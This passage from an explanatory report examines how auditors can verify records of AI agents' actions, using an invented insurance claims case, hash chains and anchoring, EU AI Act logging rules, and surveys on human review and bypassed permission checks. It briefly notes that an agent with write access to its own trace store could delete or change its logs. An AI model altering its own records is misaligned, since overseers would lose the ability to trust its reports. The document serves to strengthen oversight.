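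The forward query has the same limitation. It lists the 52 payments that version 3 could have affected, but some may be for 300 euros, where neither limit would have made a difference. The insurer can still use the list to decide which payments to check, and would sensibly start with the nine above 1,500 euros.

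## What makes a record good enough for an auditor?

Suppose the insurer has a full trace of the claims run and a lineage graph that leads from the transfer back to version 3 of the settlement guideline. An auditor can't simply accept them, because they come from the company whose payment is in dispute. The auditor must check whether anything is missing, whether anyone has edited the files since March, and whether the clerk was entitled to approve 1,900 euros.

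Published lists of what an audit needs partly overlap. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) ask for traceable tool use, tamper-evident logs, versioned policies, documented changes to an agent's memory, ways for people to override the agent, and clear responsibilities. Flux Point Studios, which sells tamper-evident logging, adds in its guide *Inference logging vs. observability* that outsiders must be able to verify the record without trusting the operator. Most of these demands fall under six tests: completeness, attribution, integrity, retention, independence and legibility.

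### Completeness

A record is incomplete if whole runs are missing or if the entry for a run leaves something out. An auditor can find missing runs by comparing the record with a list that somebody else keeps, such as the bank statement showing the claims agent's payments. If the bank made 1,240 claim payments in March and the insurer has records of only 1,236 runs that led to a payment, four payments need an explanation. If the insurer had kept only a 10% sample of its traces, it would have traces for about 124 payments, and the auditor could say little about the rest.

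The bank's statement doesn't include proposals that the software refused, because these never reach the bank. The program that checks tool calls could number every proposal in sequence, so that a gap would show that one is missing.

For the disputed run, the auditor needs at least the text of version 3, the date version 4 replaced it, and the one-line summary the clerk saw. The trace also lists the agent as version 2.3, which is useful only if the insurer can show which model and standing instructions version 2.3 used that day. Otherwise, as Flux Point Studios points out, a company can answer any complaint by claiming the model has since changed, and nobody can check.

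*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The claims run fits this position well. Every technical entry in the trace is accurate, but none shows whether the clerk was supposed to check the guideline's version or could assume the agent had the right one.

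### Attribution

Zinner (2026), in *The Agent Runtime Has to Become Inspectable*, describes a customer's compliance office asking who approved an agent's action. An engineer opens the trace, which shows every step the agent took but not whether it was allowed to take them. Zinner wants records to separate what an agent was authorised to do from what it did, and what it claimed had happened from what others can confirm.

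In the claims case, the auditor has to establish that the clerk and the agent were each authorized to act as they did. The log has the clerk's name on the approval. The auditor would also want evidence that the clerk was the one using the account, and a document authorizing clerks to approve payments of this size, such as a signed list with a limit of 2,500 euros that was valid in March. For the agent, the record should name the person at the insurer who decided it could propose settlements, and include any conditions on that permission.

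If the agent logs in to the insurer's systems with the clerk's account, the policy system will list the agent's lookups under the clerk's name, making them hard to tell apart from the clerk's own. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, recommends giving each agent its own credentials, which identify it and whoever it is acting for.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the evidence for human oversight: the named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the event that should trigger an intervention, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. It rejects the organisational chart that companies sometimes offer as proof. At the insurer, the trigger for an intervention might be any payment above the guideline's limit. The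 auditor would then ask how the clerk could have known that the limit had fallen to 1,500 euros, given a one-line summary and 39 other proposals in the batch.

### Integrity

Suppose again that version 4 of the guideline took effect on 1 March and the agent retrieved version 3 on 3 March. An employee could make the payment look proper by changing one date in the log from 3 March to 27 February. An ordinary database lets anyone with permission to edit it make this change, and the altered entry looks like any other.

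A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash function, written H, turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, while even a small change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find two different records with the same hash. In the chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

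h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the record in position i, h(i) is its hash, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table shows part of the claims run as a chain. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Record r(i) | Calculation | Stored hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 10:14: agent retrieves guideline version 3 | H(h(0), r(1)) | 7c1e |
| 2 | 3 March, 10:14: agent proposes 1,900 euros | H(7c1e, r(2)) | 04ab |
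| 3 | 3 March, 11:32: clerk approves the proposal | H(04ab, r(3)) | e95d |
| 4 | 3 March, 11:33: payment system sends 1,900 euros | H(e95d, r(4)) | 31f6 |

To verify the log, the auditor recalculates each hash from the start and compares it with the stored one. If an employee has changed the date in entry 1, the check goes as follows:

1. The auditor calculates the hash of the altered entry and gets b802. The stored hash is 7c1e, so the check fails at entry 1.
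2. Suppose the employee has thought of this and replaced 7c1e with b802. Entry 1 now passes. But the auditor needs h(1) to calculate h(2), and H(b802, r(2)) doesn't give 04ab, so the check fails at entry 2.
3. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every later hash in the log, including those that belong to other customers' claims.

Deleting, inserting or reordering entries in the middle of the log breaks the chain in the same way. If somebody removes entry 3, the auditor calculates the hash of entry 4 from 04ab instead of the e95d that the software used, so the results differ. Removing entries from the end is harder to spot. A log that stops after entry 2 is still a consistent chain, so the auditor needs outside evidence that more entries existed.

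When a check fails, the auditor learns that something changed after the software wrote it, but can't tell from the hashes what the original date was or who altered it. To find out, the insurer would need an untouched backup and a log of who had access.

### Lodging a hash with an outside party

The insurer itself can alter a hash-chained log without detection. It has all the records, the hash function H is public, and an ordinary computer can recalculate millions of hashes quickly. Once the insurer has recalculated every hash from the altered entry to the end, the log passes every check. Digital signatures don't prevent this if the insurer holds the signing key, because it can sign the new version too.

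The usual remedy, often called anchoring, is to give a recent hash to an outside party at regular intervals. The insurer might send the day's last hash to its audit firm every night. If an employee changes the retrieval date in October and rebuilds the chain, the auditor recalculates the hashes up to the last entry of 3 March and finds that the result doesn't match the one the firm received that night. Each hash depends on everything before it, so the firm needs only the latest one to protect the whole log up to that point. A hash from SHA-256, a common hash function, is 32 bytes, so a year of daily hashes takes up less than 12 kilobytes. The audit firm sees none of the customers' data.

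Flux Point Studios, which sells anchoring, records its hashes on Cardano, a public blockchain, at a stated cost of 0.2 to 0.3 units of Cardano's currency each time. The hashes only have to be kept somewhere the insurer can't alter them, so an audit firm's or a regulator's own archive would also work.

Anchoring still leaves gaps. An employee who changed the date at 11 p.m. on 3 March, before the nightly hash went out, would escape detection, and a longer interval between lodgings leaves more time for such changes. A company could also keep two versions of its log, lodge hashes of both and later produce whichever version suited it. The outside party can prevent this by accepting only one hash per log per day and requiring each new log to continue from the last.

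A related technique, the Merkle tree, lets the insurer disclose one payment while keeping the rest of the log private. Software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The insurer lodges the root. To prove that an entry was in the log, it shows the auditor that entry and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, and the auditor recalculates the root and compares it with the lodged one. For a log of 100,000 entries, this takes 17 neighbouring hashes, because 2¹⁷ (131,072) is the first power of two above 100,000.

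All of these methods protect a record only after the software has written it. If the approval system enters "clerk reviewed the claim file" every time somebody clicks a button, the chain preserves that statement even when the clerk didn't read the file. If the agent relied on a note in its memory that the software didn't log, no hash is missing, so every check succeeds. A log that a vendor calls "tamper-proof" can still have these faults. The auditor can catch some of them by comparing the log with independent evidence, such as the bank's statement or the approval screen.

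### Retention

The record has to be kept for as long as somebody may dispute the action. Suppose the customer complains on 10 October about the payment of 3 March. A store that deletes traces after 90 days would have deleted this one at the beginning of June, and one that keeps them for six months would have deleted it in early September. Flux Point Studios suggests keeping observability data for 30 to 180 days, which would be too short here.

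Along with the trace, the insurer has to keep the text of version 3, the list of clerks' approval limits and a description of agent version 2.3. Without them, the auditor couldn't look up what the trace refers to. A lodged hash can't replace a lost original, because nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash, which proves only that something existed.

### Independence from the party being audited

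The auditor independence that NIST requires is of limited use if the company under audit controls all the evidence. At the insurer, the same department might run the agent, manage the trace store and select the traces that the auditor receives. In the earlier example, 52 payments relied on version 3 after its withdrawal, and 9 of them exceeded the new limit. If the department chooses which payments to hand over, it can leave out those nine. Auditors should therefore have their own read access and select the traces themselves.

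Some companies run an open-source observability tool on their own servers so that they don't have to trust a vendor. Flux Point Studios notes that these companies can still edit their own databases, so outsiders have no more reason to trust the records. If a vendor runs both the agent and the log, the insurer has to rely on a supplier that may be at fault. The insurer would then want a contractual right to the logs and, ideally, a copy at the end of each run.

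The agent is also, in a sense, a party to the dispute, so its final message is only a claim for the auditor to test. Entries written by the harness, the payment system or the bank are better evidence if the agent has no permission to write to those logs. An agent that runs code on the server that stores its traces could delete or change them, by accident or otherwise.

### Legibility to a non-engineer

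Customers, judges and most auditors don't read spans. In raw form, the guideline lookup is a block of machine-readable text with a long identifier and a time in microseconds. A lawyer would need something closer to this:

"On 3 March at 10:14, the claims agent (version 2.3) proposed a payment of 1,900 euros. It had retrieved version 3 of the settlement guideline, which allowed up to 2,000 euros. Version 4, with a limit of 1,500 euros, had replaced it on 1 March. A clerk approved the payment at 11:32 in a batch of 40."

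Each of these facts should carry a reference to the entry behind it, because a summary can be wrong, especially if a language model wrote it. The summary uses "had retrieved" instead of "because version 3 allowed up to 2,000 euros", since the lineage graph can't establish the reason for the proposal.

A readable account may also reveal problems that a technically correct log obscures. For example, a trace may list a retrieval as a success, but a claims manager will spot the problem at once on reading that the agent used a guideline withdrawn two days earlier.

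### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes detailed, binding duties on logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

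The main provisions are these:

- **Article 12, on the system.** A high-risk system must technically allow automatic recording of events over its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after the system goes on the market, and to the deployer's own monitoring.
- **Article 19, on the provider.** Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control, unless other law provides otherwise.
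- **Article 26(6), on the deployer.** The same minimum applies to deployers. In the European Commission's *Article 26*, six months is a floor, and the period must suit the system's purpose. Financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.
- **Articles 14 and 26(2), on human oversight.** The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

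Article 12 requires that a system be able to record events throughout its lifetime, but the minimum period for keeping any particular log is six months. Flux Point Studios misreads the article when it tells readers that companies must retain logs for the lifetime of the system.

Article 12 is also less specific than vendors' checklists might suggest. It doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or the version of a rule, and it doesn't require tamper-evidence. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by their face in video footage. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For everything else, the logs must give a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and companies and regulators may disagree about what that requires.

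Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system should be able to understand its limits and interpret its output correctly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that they should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output too much. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that they must be able to disregard or reverse an output and halt the system, for example with a stop button. The Act doesn't require a person to check every output, but biometric identification is again the exception. With some exemptions, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

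### When the duties apply, and to whom

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them through an amending regulation known as the Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26.

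The Omnibus also clarified an exemption for older systems. A high-risk system that is on the market or in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If an insurer starts using an agent in November 2027 to price health insurance and leaves the agent's design unchanged, the logging duties may never apply to it. However, companies often replace the model behind an agent, and each replacement might count as a significant design change.

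For products under Annex I, the European Commission may also limit specific requirements, including those on logs and oversight, where the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

The claims agent in the invented case probably falls outside these rules, because it settles storm claims and the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for people's life and health insurance. Most business agents that answer customers, process invoices or write code are in a similar position, unless a company uses them for a listed purpose such as ranking job applicants. Bookkeeping, insurance and data protection laws still apply to the 1,900-euro payment, but they weren't written with the contents of an agent's trace in mind.

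### Rules for US brokers

US securities law is stricter about integrity but applies to a narrower group of companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 covers broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. They must keep most of the records it covers for three or six years, depending on the type, and keep them easily accessible for the first two. Firms that store records electronically must either use a format that prevents overwriting and erasure, or keep a complete, time-stamped trail of every change and deletion that lets them re-create the original.

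A hash chain alone would not satisfy the rule, because it shows that a record was changed but cannot restore the original. The rule also applies by type of record. It would cover a message an agent sent to a customer about the firm's business, as it would an employee's message, but it has no separate category for prompts or tool calls.

In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results difficult to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. These remarks are guidance, and firms' binding duties are still those in the existing rules.

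### Standards and advice

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC are developing a standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. According to ISO, it describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage, and ISO lists it as "under publication". iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the planned European edition, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gave June 2027 as the publication date. Smith reported that a second European standard, prEN 18229-1, had only reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on a draft.

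Using such a standard is voluntary. But if the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A cited logging standard could therefore settle much of what "appropriate" means in Article 12. For now, companies designing their logs have to guess part of what it means.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends giving agents identities so that a company can track what each one does and establish who is accountable for it. The framework is voluntary and would apply equally to the claims agent and to a high-risk system.

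In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international meeting of AI developers, government institutes and academics that produced ten principles for managing agents. One of them, auditability, is that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards. Under this principle, developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Companies that use agents should protect the logs and make any tampering detectable. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the records consistent.

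This advice matches the six tests much more closely than the AI Act does. The participants say regulators are converging on a baseline that includes tamper-evident audit trails, which is an optimistic reading of Article 12. For now, an insurer that wants to defend the 1,900-euro payment would do better to follow the advice than to wait for a law that may never cover its agent.

### Observability, lineage and audit compared

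The entries for observability and lineage describe typical practice. Those for audit describe what an auditor needs.

| | Observability | Lineage | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find faults and control costs | Trace what a result depended on | Establish whether an action was proper |
| Main user | Engineers | Data teams and investigators | Auditors, regulators, courts and customers |
| Unit recorded | A trace of one run, divided into spans | A link between a source, a step and a result | An action, with the rule, the authority and the evidence behind it |
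| Completeness | Often a sample, with prompts and tool results left out by default | Limited to the links that the software captures | Every action in scope, compared with an outside list |
| Retention | Days to months | Varies; ideally as long as anyone uses the results | As long as a dispute or legal duty can arise |
| Integrity | The operator can usually edit the data | Depends on where the operator stores the links | Tamper-evident, with a hash lodged outside the company |
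| Typical unanswered question | Was the agent allowed to do this? | Did the source influence the decision? | Did the person who approved the action think about it? |

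## How much agent work do people check by hand?

The clerk in the claims case approves 40 proposals in one batch. If every run makes four tool calls, as the disputed run did, the batch contains 160 tool calls, and the clerk approves the 40 that submit a proposal. The insurer therefore checks 100% of its agent's work if we count decisions, but 25% if we count tool calls. A survey of companies would list the insurer as one that uses human review, and all three results would be the same even if the clerk hadn't read the proposals.

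Published estimates of human checking use all of these units, and people who quote them often swap one unit for another. The figure that people verify 69% of agentic AI decisions is an example.

### Dynatrace's survey of 919 leaders

The 69% comes from Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI in 2026* (2026). The research firm Y2 Analytics surveyed 919 senior leaders in 15 countries for Dynatrace in November and December 2025. All of them were involved in or responsible for agent projects, and their organisations had annual revenues of at least $100 million. Because the survey covered large organisations that already use or test agents, it doesn't measure how common agents are in business generally.

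As an observability vendor, Dynatrace has a stake in the results, and it concludes from the survey that companies need observability to control their agents. In August 2026, Dynatrace (2026) confirmed that it also intended to buy Arize, whose tools evaluate AI systems. (That announcement accompanied another survey of 919 people. They were IT leaders at larger companies, and it is a separate study.)

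Half of the respondents had agent projects in production for selected uses, 44% had broad adoption in some departments, and 23% had mature, company-wide integration. The shares for the six stages add up to 223%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one stage. An organisation with one mature agent and three early pilots would count under both stages. The 23% is therefore a share of respondents, not of agents, and can't be added to the other figures.

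Agent use also varies by function. In IT operations, 70% of respondents used agents, and 46% had them in or near production. In finance and accounting, the function closest to the claims agent's work, the figures were 28% and 10%.

Dynatrace also asked how organisations validate and monitor their agents:

- 47% named human review of agents' outputs as a validation measure, second only to data quality checks (50%).
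- 44% manually reviewed the communication between agents.
- 27% recorded comprehensive logs and traces as a validation measure.

The 27% looks low because 52% said, in answer to another question, that they monitored agents with logging, metrics and traceability tools. A company can have these tools without using its logs to validate decisions, which would fit the difference between observability and audit. But Dynatrace didn't print its questions, and different wording could explain the gap just as well.

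### Decisions or respondents?

Dynatrace presents the 69% as a share of decisions, but in the same chapter it writes that humans validate agents' decisions "for more than two-thirds of respondents", which would make it a share of respondents. In that case, the humans at those respondents' organizations might check every decision or only one in a hundred.

In Dynatrace's earlier survey, *The State of Observability 2025* (2025), respondents "say humans verify 69% of AI-powered decisions at their organizations". This reads as if each leader estimated a percentage and Dynatrace averaged the estimates. If the 2026 survey used the same method, its figure also comes from estimates rather than a count of decisions.

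An average of this kind gives every organisation the same weight, however many decisions its agents make. Suppose there are only three organisations:

| Organisation | Agents' decisions per month | Share checked | Decisions checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 97% | 970 |
| C | 98,000 | 10% | 9,800 |

The average of the three shares is (100 + 97 + 10) / 3 = 69%, but people checked only 11,770 of the 100,000 decisions, or about 12%. The average could also be too low, if the heaviest users of agents checked the largest share. That seems less likely, since checking takes people's time, but the survey has no data on it.

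The leaders may not have known the true share either. To estimate it well, a vice-president of engineering would need to know how many decisions the agents made and how many of them a person looked at.

It is also hard to reconcile the 69% with the 47% who named human review. If only 47% of organisations have people review outputs, the average across all organisations can't exceed 47%, even if those organisations check every single decision:

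0.47 × 100% + 0.53 × 0% = 47%

To reach 69%, many of the other organisations must have people verifying decisions in a way they didn't call human review. Dynatrace lists data quality checks, reviews of drift (gradual change in a model's behaviour), and logs and traces among the ways humans validate decisions, so a decision might count as verified if an engineer maintains an automated check on the data. Respondents may also have named only their main measures, since they chose three or four out of ten on average. Unless this explains the whole gap, the 69% includes decisions whose output nobody read.

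### The margin of error

Dynatrace gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3.2 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. This is what the standard formula gives for a share p of 50% in a random sample of n = 919 people:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/919) ≈ 0.032

The formula assumes that the respondents are a random sample and that the result is a share of respondents. The sample probably wasn't random. It has exactly 100 people each from the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, and 50 each from Canada, Mexico, France and Italy, which suggests quotas.

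If the 69% is an average of estimates, its margin of error depends on how widely the estimates varied. With a standard deviation of 30 points, for example, the margin would be about 1.9 points. The calculation covers only sampling error. It leaves out errors from leaders who guess wrong or understand "verified" differently, which could easily be larger than three points, so a narrower margin wouldn't make the figure more trustworthy.

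### The same number a year earlier

The 2025 survey's 69% figure came from a different question, which covered AI-powered decisions of every kind. Y2 Analytics surveyed 842 senior leaders in IT, security and related functions in six countries in the first half of the year.

The match may be a coincidence. Even if the true share had been identical both times, two random samples of these sizes would round to the same whole percentage about one time in five. Leaders may also tend to estimate such a share at about 70%, whatever kind of AI they are asked about. Either way, the earlier figure doesn't corroborate the later one, because it wasn't specific to agents.

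In the 2025 survey, 99% of respondents who worked in AI governance reported that their organisation validated AI decisions with measures that people monitored. The question was so broad that an organisation checking one decision a week could truthfully give that answer.

### How the figures changed in the retelling

Some of the confusion between projects and respondents started with Dynatrace. Its press release (Dynatrace, 2026) put about 50% of *projects* at the proof-of-concept or pilot stage, but in the full report, 49% of *respondents* were scaling pilots and 36% were running early pilots. The download page, *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* (Dynatrace, 2026), also lists 50% of projects in limited production and 23% in mature integration, although both figures are shares of respondents.

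The regional breakdown in the press release also adds up to 948 people instead of 919. It lists 206 respondents in the United States, but the full report lists 150. The 2025 survey had 206 Americans, so somebody probably copied the old number. This doesn't affect the 69%, but it is a reason to quote the full report.

Journalists then made further changes. Digitalisation World's *The role of observability in the evolution of agentic AI* reports that fully autonomous agents make 13% of decisions, but 13% is the share of respondents who build only autonomous agents. Quinn's *Only 13% of Firms Use Fully Autonomous AI* follows the press release on the 13%, but another 64% of respondents build both autonomous and supervised agents, so 77% build at least some autonomous ones. Quinn also applies the production-stage figures of 50%, 44% and 23% only to organisations with eleven or more projects, although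 they refer to everyone in the survey.

The 2025 figure had a similar history. Dynatrace (2025) wrote in its press release that 69% of AI-powered decisions "still include human-in-the-loop processes", which is a looser claim than saying that humans verify them. Greenberg used the looser version in the headline *Human-in-the-loop Still in 69% of AI Decisions as Adoption Soars*. Industrial Production's *Trust remains the key to AI success*, a story about German companies, opened with the 69% figure and only later explained that 125 of the 842 respondents were German.

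Dynatrace's survey shows, at most, that leaders of large organisations believe people help check most of their agents' decisions.

### What developers of deployed agents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and collected 306 responses between July and October 2025. They separately interviewed the developers of 20 agents that were in production or in pilots with real users. Most of the team work at American universities, and some are at IBM or the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Companies including Google, Amazon and IBM supported the research with gifts.

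The main results rest on far fewer than 306 responses, because Pan and colleagues kept only the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so each got fewer than 86 answers. The conference abstract of *Measuring Agents in Production* gives the survey size as 86, which is closer to the number of responses behind the findings.

Developers of 60 systems reported how many steps their agent ran before a person intervened. The number was below ten in 68% of the systems and below five in 47%. If the 60 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 12 percentage points.

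Even when an agent runs only a few steps, a person may not check each one. The trace of the claims run has five model calls and four tool calls. If each call counts as a step, the agent runs nine steps and falls within the 68%. But the clerk sees only a one-line summary and none of the lookups behind it.

The question about evaluation had only 31 answers, of which 74% included human evaluation. With so few answers, the true share among such systems could be anywhere from 59% to 90%. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% used a language model to judge outputs, while 42% used fixed rules. The answers don't show which method each team relied on most, so they can't confirm the abstract's description of these teams as depending "primarily" on human evaluation.

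The 74% includes experts who help write test questions before an agent goes live. It doesn't measure how many outputs they check afterwards, though people often quote it as if it did. In some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, a model scored its confidence in each response, and experts then reviewed those with low scores and a random sample of the rest.

Suppose such a team's agent produces 1,000 outputs, and experts review the 200 doubtful ones and 5% of the other 800. They check 200 + 40 = 240 outputs, or 24%. The 74% would include this team as well as one that checks every output.

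The interviews also include agents under much tighter control. One agent recommends fixes for faults in a live computer system, and engineers carry out any fix themselves. Another has read-only access to the live system, which it uses to diagnose faults and write reports for engineers.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample isn't representative. They recruited survey respondents through professional networks and through events and an online course at Berkeley, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. A team that had stopped supervising its agent might also be less willing to tell researchers about it. The study is good evidence that people are closely involved with many working agents, but much weaker evidence about how many.

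### Human involvement in a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is based on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, rather than on what people remember or choose to report. The calls came from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to connect their software to its Claude models. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the data, so they had Claude classify each call from the surrounding text.

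By this classification, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. When its researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, the "no human involvement" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes labeled work as involving a human when it didn't. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages has human-written text in its prompt even if nobody supervises it.

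There is also an error in the opposite direction, because Anthropic can't see what its customers do with an agent's output. If the claims agent ran on Claude, the clerk's approval would happen in the insurer's own system, and all four tool calls might look unsupervised. So the 73% is an upper bound on what Claude could correctly identify from the text, but people may check more than that. Anthropic doesn't know how large either error is overall.

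People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. A company that averages the two would overestimate human involvement in its agents' most complex work.

The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. The separate totals for irreversibility and human involvement don't show how many of these a person approved, which is what an auditor would most want to know. Some of the actions may have been tests, which Claude couldn't reliably distinguish from live use.

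The sample also favours certain kinds of agent. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and an agent that makes 200 calls in a run counts 50 times as much as one that makes four. The figures cover only one provider's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Still, this is the only study here based on a large number of observed actions.

### Approvals in Claude Code

Anthropic knows more about Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it can follow whole sessions. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users could switch this off, and they did so more often the longer they had used the product. Those with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750 sessions.

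Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic sees this as a move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but an interruption shows only that somebody was watching at that moment. A user who never interrupts may be following every step or not watching at all.

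Longer turns give people fewer natural chances to check an agent's work. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, before declining somewhat. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

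Newer figures show the same pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. By June, nearly half of command-line users had written rules that automatically allowed certain commands, and almost all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any code.

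Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether nearly all the commands were harmless or people clicked without reading.

From 14 August, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on several of its plans so that a program checks each action, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user only if the program repeatedly blocks Claude's actions. The February figures therefore describe a setup that many users no longer have. Unless many switched back, people have probably been approving fewer actions since then. Anthropic published the newer figures to justify this change, so it had a reason to pick ones that make manual approval look ineffective.

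### Can companies trace what their agents decided?

A person can approve an agent's proposal without being able to trace how the agent arrived at it, and surveys about tracing are less reassuring than surveys about checking. Dataiku (2025), which sells a platform for building AI systems, commissioned The Harris Poll to survey 812 data leaders in eight countries in August 2025. The leaders worked at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion or the regional equivalent.

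In the survey, 95% of these leaders said they lacked full visibility into how AI made decisions. This sounds worse than it is, because an insurer that could trace 99 payments out of 100 would still lack full visibility.

Only 19% of these companies always required agents to "show their work" before approval. The other 81% may include companies that ask for it most of the time, so the figure doesn't mean that four-fifths of approvals happen without an explanation. "Approval" could mean approving a single action or approving an agent for use, but under either reading, most of these companies don't require an explanation every time. Still, 52% had delayed or blocked an agent because they couldn't explain its decisions well enough.

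When Dynatrace also asked for details of technical barriers, 41% named limited visibility into how agents make or carry out decisions, and 36% had trouble tracing the effects of unintended behaviour on other systems or data. The largest group, 45%, had difficulty setting clear rules for when an agent should act alone and when it needed approval. Dynatrace doesn't specify whether all 919 respondents answered this question or only the 51% who had named technical problems with managing agents as a barrier. If only the 51% answered, the 41% is about 21% of the whole sample.

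The largest and newest survey is Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), released in October. Cisco owns Splunk, another observability vendor, and surveyed 2,050 people who work in IT operations and engineering in ten countries. Monitoring AI was a priority for 87% of them, but 56% couldn't measure things like the quality of a model's responses. IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) adds that 85% thought it important to see when a model hallucinates (makes something up), while 58% considered themselves effective at it. The 58% is a self-assessment, and a team that misses most hallucinations has no easy way to find out.

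Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* reports that 38% of respondents said their organisation hadn't decided which team should deal with a misbehaving agent. An auditor at one of these organisations who asks for the record of a disputed run may first have to find out who keeps it.

Help Net Security also pairs two of Splunk's results. It reports that 62% frequently use agents to find out why systems broke, and that more than half can't measure whether the agents get it right. But Cisco gives the second figure as 56% for AI workloads in general, and the two groups may not be the same people. If both percentages refer to the full sample, between 18% (62 + 56 − 100) and 56% of the sample belong to both groups.

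### The cost in money and time

In Splunk's survey, 57% of respondents said that telemetry (the data that observability tools collect) cost more than the infrastructure it monitored. Dubie (2026), in *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability*, reports that 60% found unexpected spikes in their bills a greater strain than consistently high costs. The 57% figure covers all telemetry, so agents account for only part of the cost, and it is based on respondents' own reports of their spending.

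*The Agentic AI Telemetry Crisis* (2026), from the telemetry vendor Apica, reports a survey of about 300 IT decision-makers that the research firm Omdia ran for the company in March 2026. Of those surveyed, 69% said that observability for agents cost more than the computing itself. This figure is unrelated to Dynatrace's 69%. If such costs are at all typical, they give companies another reason to sample their traces or delete them early.

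There is less evidence on how much time people spend checking. Help Net Security mentions a "verification tax", the time engineers spend double-checking an agent's reasoning before they trust its answer, but doesn't say how many hours this takes. In Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026), 49% of respondents said AI had reduced their routine work, 35% saw no change and 16% said it had increased. Catchpoint lists checking AI's actions among the new tasks, but its percentages reflect the net effect on routine work and don't show checking time separately. For example, an engineer who saves two hours a day with an agent and spends one of them checking it would still report a reduction.

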